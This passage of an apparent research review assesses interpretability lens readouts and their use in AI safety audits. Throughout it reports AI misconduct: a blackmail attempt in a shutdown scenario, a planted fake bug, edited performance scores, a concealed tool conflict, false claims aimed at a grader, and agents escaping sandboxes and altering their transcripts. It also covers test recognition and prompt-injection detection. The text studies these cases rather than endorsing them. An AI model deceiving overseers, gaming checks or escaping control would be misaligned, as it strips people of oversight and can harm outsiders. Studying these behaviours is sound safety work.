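The replication also tested the Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean" that appear when Qwen reads an ambiguous sentence. It suppressed these tokens by steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the vector, in this case a negative one. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally recognized the pun. With the tokens suppressed, it praised the nutritional value of eggs. Across several such prompts, Qwen recognized puns, rhymes and wordplay less often when the tokens were suppressed.

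However, neither ablating the tokens nor steering at any single position had much effect. The effect appeared only when the researchers pushed the vectors past zero at several positions at once, as far as they could while keeping Qwen coherent. Nanda accepts that this kind of steering may partly just break the model. An inexact direction makes the problem worse, because removing it leaves some of the concept behind, and pushing harder to compensate also pushes harder on whatever else the direction contains.

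Nanda trusts interventions less when the model writes a long response than when it gives a one-word answer. Suppressing a concept's direction can stop the model from writing the word for that concept. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so leaving out one word can change everything that follows, even if the concept played no part in the model's unspoken reasoning.

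## Claims about how models reach answers that rest on lens readouts

Researchers often use lens readouts to support general claims about how models reach their answers. Four have become common: that multilingual models work internally in English, that models have the right answer and then lose it, that they settle on an answer before their written reasoning reaches it, and that hints influence their answers even when they don't mention the hints. Most of the studies behind these claims also included other tests, but those tests did not always check whether the readouts supported the conclusion.

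### "The model works in English"

This claim goes back to the study in which "flower" appeared in Llama 2's middle layers while the model translated the French "fleur" into Chinese. About 90% of Llama 2's training text was in English. Wendler and colleagues picked 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could read each word's probability in both languages from the logit lens. The model had to translate a word into Chinese, repeat a Chinese word, or fill a gap in a Chinese sentence.

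When the largest version, with 80 layers, translated into Chinese, the readout was almost uniform over the vocabulary up to layer 40. The English word dominated from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word dominated in the last ten layers.

Wendler and colleagues also measured how closely Llama 2's intermediate vectors aligned with the rows of the unembedding matrix as a whole. This alignment stayed low until about layer 70, so much of what the middle layers held had little effect on any token's score. They propose that these layers hold concepts, and that the concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They did not conclude that the model translates into English and thinks there.

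A toy model shows how this could produce the same readouts. The first dimension stands for the concept of a flower and the second for the output language. In the output table, the row for "flower" is (1, −0.5) and the row for the Chinese word is (0.5, 1). A middle-layer vector of (3, 0) encodes the concept but not the language, yet the logit lens gives "flower" 82%. If the later layers then add (0, 3), the Chinese word gets 95%. The lens decodes the middle vector as English only because the English row has a larger concept component than the Chinese row.

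The tokenizer may also favor English. Every Chinese word in the study was a single token, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. On the repetition task, the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English, while for the other languages the probability of English rose first.

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied three decoding methods to the same vectors to test how much the results depend on the method. Two were the logit lens and the tuned lens. The third, which uses no output table, fits a cloud of typical vectors for each language and checks which cloud a new vector most resembles. On questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave English far more probability than the tuned lens did. In the third quarter of Llama 3.1's layers, the logit lens still showed a strong English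 signal, while the cloud method already favored the language of the question.

None of the three methods is neutral between languages. The logit lens inherits any preference for English in the unembedding matrix. The tuned lens learns to match the model's output, which is normally in the language of the question, and the cloud method learns from vectors that the model produces when it reads each language. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say which method, if any, best reflects the model's computation, because there is no known correct answer to compare the methods against.

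The pattern also varies by model. In logit-lens readouts, English competed less strongly in Aya-23 and Apertus, which are more multilingual than Llama 2. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found mostly Japanese tokens from the early layers onward in one model, even on an English question, and many Chinese tokens in two others. It describes such readouts as suggestive rather than causal evidence.

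*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) adds activation patching on the same prompts. When the target language was Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, the logit lens's probability for English function words rose from 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. When the target was Russian or Chinese, the correct script stayed rare until layer 24. Patching gave mostly the same starting layers, so the English phase is less likely to come only from the decoding. English was the other language in each of these pairs, so some of the English may still reflect the prompt rather than a general default.

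In the J-lens experiment on a Chinese antonym question, swapping English directions changed the Chinese answer, which shows that the model uses the content those directions capture. But in the toy model, the direction for "flower" consists mostly of the concept, so a swap could work even if the content were not specifically English. Swapping the directions of French words at the same layers would help settle this. If those swaps worked about as well, the model would be using a concept that several languages share. The evidence so far supports a bias toward English in the middle layers of some models, but not the claim that they translate into English and back.

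### "The model had the right answer and then lost it"

A model shown example questions with false answers may start giving false answers too. According to the summary by Ostrow and colleagues, Halawi and colleagues (2024) found that such examples disrupt the model's predictions only after a critical layer. Similarly, a tuned lens was more accurate at some middle layer than the model's final answer. These results may seem to show that the middle layers contained the correct answer and the late layers overrode it.

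Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for lost answers without using misleading examples. They asked eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families 500 factual questions each, such as where a person was born. They counted a question as a failure when the first token of the right answer did not rank first among tokens containing a letter or digit.

For each failure, they took the right token's best score between 40% and 90% of the way through the model. They called the answer readable if this score beat the best scores of up to eight decoys (answers to other questions of the same type). They did this with the logit lens, a tuned lens, and a probe trained to tell right answers from decoys. As a control, they trained a second probe on randomly chosen "right" answers. The table gives the results for four of the models.

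| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Probe | Control | All three readers | Overlap of the two lenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.0% | 42.5% | 30.2% | 12.6% | 13.4% | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.8% | 41.5% | 27.2% | 13.3% | 14.9% | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 25.6% | 37.8% | 30.3% | 10.6% | 10.8% | 0.36 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.5% | 41.7% | 30.6% | 10.0% | 16.0% | 0.50 |

Ranking the right answer and eight decoys at random would put the right answer first 11% of the time, close to the control's score. Across the eight models, 23% to 42% of failures were readable with the logit lens, so the lens picks up some information about the right answer.

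The two lenses often disagree, however, about which failures are readable. Of Llama-3.1-8B's 358 failures, the logit lens flagged 129 and the tuned lens 152, but only about 90 were flagged by both. That is an overlap of 0.47, as a share of the 191 failures flagged by at least one lens. If the lenses flagged failures independently at the same rates, they would share about 55, for an overlap of 0.24. The lenses therefore agree more than chance would predict, but a claim that the model "had" the answer to a particular question may depend on which lens was used.

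The larger problem is the claim that the model "lost" the right answer. Suppose a model says that a Polish poet was born in Kraków when the right answer is Warsaw. Warsaw might beat decoys such as Lima and Osaka only because the poet's name looks Polish. The answer would then be readable even if Kraków had been ahead of Warsaw at every layer. Showing that a model lost the right answer requires at least finding it ahead of the eventual wrong answer at an earlier layer.

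Ruscio and Thompson also edited the final vector, raising its component along the correct answer's direction to the level typical of correct answers. This made the correct first token the top prediction in 83% to 92% of failures, compared with less than 1% after random changes of the same size. But the edit supplies the answer from outside, so it could work even if the model never had it.

Readable failures were no easier to repair. When Ruscio and Thompson paired readable and unreadable failures with similar gaps between the right and wrong tokens, the edit repaired the readable ones less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points, though the uncertainty interval included zero in three models. If "readable" meant that the model had almost said the right answer, one would expect the edit to repair readable failures more often. Even with the edit, the full answer was right in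 only 31% to 38% of failures.

A better test used questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another. Ruscio and Thompson copied the vector entering the last quarter of the layers from the successful run into the failing one. The right first token then won in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the vector came from a different question. The models could retrieve these facts, but the failing runs already lacked something before the last quarter of the layers. The late layers did not discard the right answer when the vector they received supported it strongly enough. The test had only 18 to 45 such pairs per model, so the result may not hold for other failures.

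### "The model settled its answer before its reasoning ended"

A model could settle on its answer early and keep writing, in which case its written reasoning would be a poor record of how it decided. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for this in nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. They divided each written solution into steps and applied the logit lens at the end of each one. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3, and compared this with whether the answer had already appeared in the text.

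The two matched on 61.9% of steps on average. Li and colleagues sorted about 168,000 mismatches into five overlapping categories, and 58% were what they call confabulated steps. They conclude that models often settle on an answer and then keep writing plausible text.

The definition of a confabulated step does not support this conclusion by itself. A step qualifies if the lens and the text disagree and the answer's probability has changed by less than 0.02 since the previous step, even if that probability is low. If the text has mentioned the answer but its probability under the lens stays at 0.01, every later step qualifies, although the lens shows no commitment. This could easily happen, because a solution may mention the right option as one of several still being considered, and because the lens decodes a prediction of the next token, which is seldom the answer at the end of a step.

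Some of the study's own figures suggest that it happened. An estimated 85% of confabulated steps came from solutions in which the lens readout was never two or more steps ahead of the text. In Gemma 3 27B, whose design compresses its output probabilities, the readout was never that far ahead in any solution, and every mismatch was a confabulated step.

Li and colleagues examined 1,704 confabulated steps more closely. The answer's average probability across them was 0.85, which supports their interpretation for this subset. They also stress that the committed answer never changed during these steps, but this is weaker evidence because they had selected the steps for their lack of change.

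In one example from Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B was asked for the minimum of an expression. When the model completed the derivation by writing an inequality ending in "= 16", the lens gave the answer a probability of 0. The probability was 1 at the next step, where the model wrote that the minimum is therefore 16. Li and colleagues acknowledge that for such problems the lens may track the model's commitment to the answer token rather than its knowledge of the solution.

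The results on ProsQA, a set of planning problems, are also hard to explain if models settle on an answer before writing out their reasoning. Accuracy was near zero when models had to answer immediately and above 94% when they could write out their reasoning. The models may have needed the first few written steps to find the answer. Or they may have scored near zero because they failed to answer in the expected format.

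Li and colleagues checked the logit lens against two other decoding methods. A tuned lens gave the same result, committed or not, on at least 99.2% of steps in four combinations of model and task. Patchscopes gave the same result on about 75%, and in nearly all the other cases only Patchscopes decoded the answer.

High agreement on a yes-or-no verdict can mean little when one verdict is rare. If two lenses each mark 1% of steps as committed and never mark the same step, they still agree on 98% of steps. In Ruscio and Thompson's study, the logit lens and the tuned lens agreed on 72% of Llama-3.1-8B's failures, counting those that neither flagged, but both flagged fewer than half of the failures that at least one of them flagged. Li and colleagues also trained their tuned lens on only 30 problems, so it may have stayed close to the logit lens if they initialized it as a copy, as is usual.

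All three decoders also end with the model's own unembedding matrix, so they can share its biases. A tuned lens can infer an answer from clues in the vector, and Patchscopes runs further layers that may compute it. Agreement between the decoders, especially on individual steps, makes it less likely that a result is a quirk of one of them. But agreement cannot show that the model's answer is fixed, because that depends on whether the remaining text could still change it.

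Li and colleagues tested this by editing the reasoning text. Replacing steps that fell only into the confabulated category barely changed accuracy (by 0.2 percentage points), while replacing neighboring or random steps reduced it more. Accuracy was also 7.8 points higher when they cut the reasoning off at a confabulated step than at a random one. The cutoff comparison could be unfair if confabulated steps tend to come late, since more of the reasoning would then be kept. But the replacement result is good evidence that the answer did not depend on many of these steps. The lens only helped to select the steps, so this result holds even if its readouts do not measure commitment.

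Ablating the answer token's direction gave less clear results. In one case, 55% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, but this was the largest of 48 results and came from only 20 problems. Li and colleagues scaled the amount they subtracted by a factor of 1, 3, 5 or 10 and reported whichever factor changed the answer's probability most. A factor of 1 removes the direction, but a factor of 5 reverses it and makes it four times as large. At a factor of 5, one solution degenerated into repeated fragments of the answer. Some answers may therefore have changed only because the edit damaged the model.

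### "An unmentioned hint shaped the answer"

Anthropic's 2025 test counted a chain of thought as unfaithful if a hint affected the answer and the text did not mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that such a text may only be incomplete, and that the hint may still have influenced the answer through the text.

Researchers gave three small models multiple-choice questions with various hints, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer. In at least 80% of the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning did not acknowledge the hint. Some of these omissions were due to chance. The researchers generated 128 texts per question with the professor hint and kept those that gave the hinted answer. They estimated that the probability of at least one acknowledgment in a draw of 16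 of these texts was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for the two Llama models.

Zaman and Srivastava took texts without words such as "Stanford" or "professor" and applied the logit lens to what attention adds at each layer. They looked for positions where a hint word reached the top five at any layer. These were often near the word "answer", at contrasts such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps. They suggested, based on the last pattern, that the hint may shape the explanation's structure.

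The readouts are weak evidence that the hint influenced the answer. The prompt contains the word "professor", so decoding a hint word from the attention output may show only that the model attended to that sentence. The researchers also chose the positions because hint words appeared there. A useful comparison would be a prompt that mentions a Stanford professor who recommends nothing. If "professor" appeared at the same positions, the readouts would provide little evidence of the hint's influence.

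Causal mediation analysis gives stronger evidence. It divides the hint's effect into a direct part and a part that passes through the written reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava combined prompts and reasoning texts from runs with and without the hint. The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

| Prompt | Reasoning text | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | From the run without the hint | 0.10 |
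| With the hint | From the run without the hint | 0.30 |
| Without the hint | From the run with the hint | 0.45 |

Changing only the prompt gives a direct effect of 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, and changing only the reasoning gives an indirect effect of 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, though its size relative to the direct effect varied. The direct effect was usually larger when the hint was metadata that gave the answer outright, while the indirect effect was usually larger when black squares marked the answer. In Qwen3-32B, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect, meaning that the reasoning written with the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

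These results show that a hint can change the answer through a text that does not acknowledge it, but not that the hint guided the reasoning. A text that ends with a statement that B is correct will make the model more likely to answer B, even if everything before that statement is a rationalization.

The word "unmentioned" is also questionable. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to judge whether each text acknowledged the hint, but it identified only 31% of the texts they had marked themselves as acknowledging it. They repeated two of their other tests on texts with no hint words and reached the same conclusions, but they do not report repeating the mediation analysis on such texts.

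Most importantly for lenses, the mediation analysis swapped whole texts and did not intervene directly on the decoded vectors. It supports the claim about hints but doesn't test whether the representation decoded as "professor" affected the answer. One could test that by ablating the hint's direction where the lens detects it and checking whether the model returns to its original answer.

### Checks that made a difference

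The easiest check is whether a lens reproduces the model's own output at the last layer. An earlier version of Ruscio and Thompson's study failed this check because their code normalized the final vector twice. For Qwen2.5-3B, decoding that vector gave the model's top token on 16% of test prompts before the correction and on 98% after it. Ruscio and Thompson had first reported that raising the right answer's direction almost never helped this model. In the corrected study, it worked in 91% of failures, although the prompts had also changed.

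Comparisons with plausible alternatives did more to clarify what a readout meant. Tests with decoys and random labels showed that the methods for recovering lost answers had found real information. The overlap between lenses showed how little could be learned from them about individual questions. The study of early commitment tracked only the correct answer's token, so a model firmly committed to a wrong answer would look undecided. Tracking the tokens for every answer option would have avoided this.

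Interventions helped most when they changed the thing the claim was about. Replacing written steps tested whether the answer still depended on them, and swapping reasoning texts tested whether a hint influenced the answer through the text. But strengthening the right answer in the final vector gave almost no evidence about whether an earlier layer had contained it.

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a web agent based on Qwen2.5-7B that often tried to use page elements that did not exist. The logit lens suggested that the agent had settled on a strategy, such as searching, that the page did not support. A probe on the last token of the prompt could partly predict these errors before the agent wrote anything. It scored an invented action above a valid one 80% of the time. But such a probe might only detect pages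 where errors are likely, so prediction alone does not show an early decision. Even a successful intervention may depend on details of the prompt.

Aghzal and colleagues therefore also steered the model along a probe's direction, which corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. But when they changed the list of available actions from JSON to a numbered list, the probes became much less accurate and steering much less effective. The direction evidently causally influenced the agent's choice, but it was at least partly tied to how the prompt listed the actions.

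## What lens readouts have added to safety audits

In a safety audit, investigators look for behavior that a model's developers did not intend, such as cheating on a task or acting better during a test than in ordinary use. They could use a readout to find leads to check by other means, to corroborate something they have already found, or to help clear a model when nothing worrying appears. In the best-documented cases, most of them from Anthropic, readouts provided leads and corroboration. Where researchers could check what a decoder missed, the results are evidence against using one to clear a model.

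### Detecting prompt injections

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens could detect prompt injections that told a model to ignore its other instructions and print a particular answer. They recorded each prompt's readouts from the first layer to the last and used standard statistical methods to flag sequences unlike those of normal prompts, without reading the words the lens produced.

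The lens-based method separated injected prompts from normal ones almost perfectly on five tasks. But on most tasks it did no better than a simple baseline that didn't use the lens and only measured how far the model's hidden states lay from their usual range. The hidden states evidently contained a sign of the injection, but turning them into token probabilities added little.

Neither method tells an investigator what is wrong with a flagged prompt. Readable words might, which is why the J-lens attracted auditors.

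### Alarming words and what the model did next

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes several audits with the J-lens. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with access to a company's email. It learned that an executive was having an affair and was planning to shut the assistant down that day. While the model read about the affair, the readouts contained "leverage", "scandal" and the first half of "blackmail". When it read about the shutdown, they contained "threat", "survival" and "preservation". Just before the model began its response, they contained "leverage", "threatening" and "murder".

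Yet Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 responses. The decoded words suggest that it had recognized the opportunity, or at least the kind of story it was reading. An auditor who took them as evidence of intent would have raised a false alarm.

Other words in the readouts, such as "fake" and "fictional", suggested that the model represented the scenario as artificial. Gurnee and colleagues picked out 28 such tokens from six versions of the prompt. They ablated the tokens' J-lens directions at every position in the middle layers and generated 30 responses to each version.

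| | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that called the scenario a test | 71% | 3% |
| Responses that attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

If the ablation had no effect and the responses were independent, all 13 attempts would come from the ablated model less than once in 8,000 repetitions of the experiment. So the ablation revealed a tendency that the ordinary test had not.

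The readout mainly supplied the directions to ablate. The unablated model had usually written that the scenario was a test, so an auditor could have learned from the text that it recognized the test. The ablation may also have worked partly by stopping the model from writing words such as "scenario" and "testing" in its reasoning, which is the problem Nanda raised about long responses. In most of the ablated responses, the model still refused on ethical grounds, so recognizing the test was only one reason for its good behavior.

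In another audit, an AI agent invited Claude Opus 4.5 to search for anything it was curious about, then returned fabricated results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Opus 4.5 ignored them and reported invented progress in interpretability instead. The J-lens readout within the fabricated results contained "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison", which suggests that the model had processed them, although its answer alone could give the opposite impression.

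Gurnee and colleagues conclude that Opus 4.5 left the results out because it took them for a prompt injection. The readout is better evidence that the model took the results for an injection than that this caused the omission. To show causation, they would have had to ablate this recognition, as they did in the blackmail test, and see whether the model then mentioned the results.

They also describe four cases from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

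| What Opus 4.6 did | Words in the readout | When they appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to find a software bug, then decided to plant one and present it as a discovery | "panic", "fake" | As it changed course, before its text mentioned deception |
| Edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system | "manipulation", "realistic" | As it typed the false values and as it decided to make the edit |
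| Replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one without saying so | "hiding", "secret" | As it called the tool and just after the wrong result |
| Had a second AI agent approve its action, then treated this as human approval | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" | As it wrote the message and as it acted |

In all four cases, the transcript already shows the misconduct. The readouts help determine whether the model represented its action as deceptive or made an innocent mistake. A readout of "fake" as the model decides to add an invented bug is fairly good evidence that it represented the action as deceptive. "Hiding" is weaker evidence, because it appeared before the tool had returned anything, and the system prompt had described tool calls as private.

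A similar case shows how much the interpretation of motives can depend on the decoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, along with a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The researchers read its vectors with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), whose descriptions referred to deception at the token where the model gave its answer, but not earlier. They therefore think that the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. In the J-lens case, "secret" appeared as soon as the wrong result did, which might suggest an earlier intention.

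The descriptions also suggested that Opus 4.6 had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and then relied on that answer. To check this, the team used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. In the graph, both the early answer and the tool's result contributed to the final answer, but the early answer contributed more. This supports the team's account of where the number came from, but it isn't evidence for their view that the model had no plan to deceive.

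### Tracing a fault to the training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" does not seem to explain the switch, because the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

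The same pattern appeared in five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. Long before the model switched, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language it would use and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to persistently represent the user's first language as something other than English.

This led the team to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer mistakenly left in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language. The team searched the training data and found examples like this.

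Here the readouts pointed to a cause that was not obvious from the transcripts, and the team could confirm without relying on the descriptions that the faulty data existed. Retraining without that data would show whether it was the whole cause.

The NLA played a smaller part in a case the team calls answer thrashing, in which Opus 4.6 kept writing 48 although its own calculations gave 24. The investigators already suspected that the model had memorized a wrong answer from its training data, and they used the NLA to examine that explanation.

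The audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, also included a case involving motive. The model was told not to use macros, a kind of shortcut, in a programming task. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The descriptions suggested that it was thinking about how a grader would score the work and meant the line to mislead that grader, although it wrote nothing of the kind. Anyone who compared the code with the instructions could have found the false statement, but the descriptions added an explanation for it, which Anthropic published in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release.

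Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this kind of reasoning with the experiment in which editing "rewarded" to "penalized" made Opus 4.6 choose odd numbers more often. That experiment is indirect support at best, because it tested a different model on an artificial task. The behavior also changed with small details of the prompt and apparently did not replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

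### Audits of models with a planted flaw

Investigators who audit a real model do not know what they have missed, so researchers also test their tools on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to two of these on ordinary prompts. One had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and its readouts contained "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and its readouts contained "secretly" and "trick".

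An auditor would want to follow up on such words. But Gurnee and colleagues knew the flaws, so they knew which words would matter. An auditor without that knowledge would have to notice "bias" among all the other words in the readouts and realize it referred to reward models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a more realistic test, in which the auditor did not know the flaw. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training texts described a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded only if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting the biases of reward models, so noticing a behavior such as adding chocolate to recipes was not enough.

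Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the target's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found NLA descriptions of it as a known reward-model bias. NLAs also improved the results of agents that could search all the training data. Sparse autoencoders, which break a vector into features from a learned dictionary, did not reliably help.

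The team chose the NLA's layer using knowledge that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack. Earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of this model, so the team trained the NLA there. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through, the depth used for the team's main Claude NLAs, mentioned individual biases but not reward models, so an audit at that depth could have missed the cause.

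The grading may also have helped. An earlier version of the scoring rules gave little credit for evidence from inside the model. The team considered this unfair and added a rule that credited it. They then adjusted the grader until it agreed with two authors' judgments on 22 reports, and kept it fixed for all the audits.

It is also unclear whether the descriptions reflected the model organism's activations or what the NLA had itself learned. The NLA started as a copy of the model organism, so it had also learned the contents of the fictional study and may have drawn on them when it described chocolate as a known bias. This hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to find out what a model has learned, but it would matter for a claim that the model's activations represented reward models while it wrote the recipe.

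Giving agents an NLA brought no benefit when they could search only the early training texts. Those texts included the descriptions of the study, which agents often found almost immediately by searching for "reward model". Elsewhere, NLAs helped agents connect a strange habit to its cause, but they did not help agents find significantly more of the individual biases in any condition.

### Does the model know that it is being tested?

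If a model recognizes a test and behaves better as a result, the test is a poor guide to its ordinary behavior. Developers usually look for signs of this recognition in the model's written reasoning, but the reasoning may be incomplete. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But without being asked, it mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

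Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to check whether Opus 4.6 recognized tests without writing that it did. They decoded the vectors at 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the descriptions referred to a test. This flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model had never written that it was being tested. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, gives a figure of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems.

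A rule that flags a response when just one of 50 descriptions mentions a test could easily produce false alarms. If each description had a 1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, the rule would flag about 40% of responses. In ordinary use, however, it flagged only 2 of 50 coding sessions by Anthropic's own staff, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

No one can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so the team changed things that should affect this belief. They steered the model toward or away from a direction associated with testing, and the share of flagged responses rose or fell accordingly. They also had Claude rewrite prompts from 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. On every evaluation, the share of flagged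 responses fell or stayed the same, though some differences were small enough to be noise.

These checks support comparisons between evaluations. But as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, a flagged share of 20% does not necessarily mean the model recognized the test 20% of the time.

The blackmail evaluation suggests that the NLA can miss a model's recognition that it is being tested. It gave the best comparison between the NLA's descriptions and the model's text because it was the only evaluation in which Opus 4.6 often wrote that it was being tested. The NLA flagged fewer responses than the text did, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from responses that run to thousands. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written statement did not mention a test. If the decoder can miss this recognition while the model is writing about it, the lack of a mention elsewhere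 is weak evidence that the model suspects nothing.

### A model that marks its own suspicion

Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism that shows in each answer whether it has recognized a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training taught the model to keep using the sign but stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning. When its prompt identified it as a member of this family, it added the sign to 99.7% of its answers to a set of exam questions. When the prompt also stated that this was not an evaluation, the rate fell to 0.1%.

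The researchers then tried to predict the sign from vectors they recorded before the model wrote it. For the J-lens, they compared the probabilities of two groups of words, one about evaluation and one about deployment, meaning ordinary use. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen answer with the sign scores higher than a randomly chosen answer without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the best version of each detector, applied just before the model started reasoning.

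| Prompts | J-lens word groups | Linear probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (conversations with real users) | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (built to study test recognition) | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (also built to study it) | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The J-lens had the highest median, but it was no better than guessing on Triggers, and Donnelly and colleagues call none of the detectors reliable. These scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because the table gives the best of the 22 J-lens readouts and the best of the ten probes that the researchers tried. The choice of words made a large difference. Another J-lens readout, which they label as Anthropic's, had a median of only 0.531.

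On BBH, simply using the prompt's first word, which is either "Answer" or "Make", would have beaten them all, predicting the sign with an AUC of 0.973. As in the 2023 test of prompt injections, comparison with a simple baseline shows that we may learn little about a decoder from a respectable score.

The test may understate how well the detectors work, for two reasons. First, the researchers fitted all of them to the original Qwen model so that they could not learn what the sign meant, and the later training may have changed how the model represents evaluation. Second, the sign is an imperfect label. It tended to appear on prompts that the original model had called test questions (a rank correlation of 0.42), but not on prompts that model had flagged as possible attempts by the user to test its behavior (−0.09). In workplace scenarios designed to elicit misconduct, the sign appeared in only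 0.4% of responses even when the prompt stated that the scenario was an evaluation.

The model organism therefore mostly shows recognition of exam-like questions, while a safety auditor worries more about a model that suspects a trap. But exam questions are the easy case, because the cues are obvious. Until a decoder does well on them, an auditor cannot treat a lack of evaluation-related words in its output as a sign that the model mistook a test for real use.

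Gurnee and colleagues give a further reason not to clear a model on this basis. They warn that sufficiently practiced misbehavior might bypass the content that the J-lens shows, as other automatic tasks do.

### What investigators relied on after real incidents

In 2026, AI models harmed or endangered outsiders during several security tests. The inquiries that followed show how much investigators rely on readouts when the question is urgent.

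Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by having AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth incident was found only when staff assembled material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then filtered about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. Anthropic found no other case of similar severity.

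This is the closest any of these investigations came to clearing a model, and it depended on reading text. Text was enough because the investigators were looking for actions, which leave traces in a transcript. Searching for a motive this way would be much harder.

In another incident, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. The central question afterward was the model's motive, in particular whether it believed that those people were part of the simulation.

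Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test and studied what the model did and wrote. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

A readout containing "simulation" would not have shown whether the model believed it was in a simulation, because the word would be just as likely to appear if the model were using the idea as an excuse. Ablating the concept and counting the attacks, as in the blackmail test, would at least show whether the concept affected the model's behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

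Lens readouts seem to have played no part in investigating the largest incident. In July 2026, AI agents in a security test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) reports that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" don't appear in METR's 91-page report or in OpenAI's own 51 pages. The outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board.

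Those transcripts were not fully trustworthy. The agents had looked for ways to alter them, and METR found successful alterations in about 7% of those it evaluated. A reading of the model's vectors would therefore have been valuable, but it was no longer possible. Investigators can recover the vectors by running a transcript through the model again, but this requires access to the model and an accurate transcript. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not either. Investigators therefore need readouts saved while the model is running if agents can edit their records.

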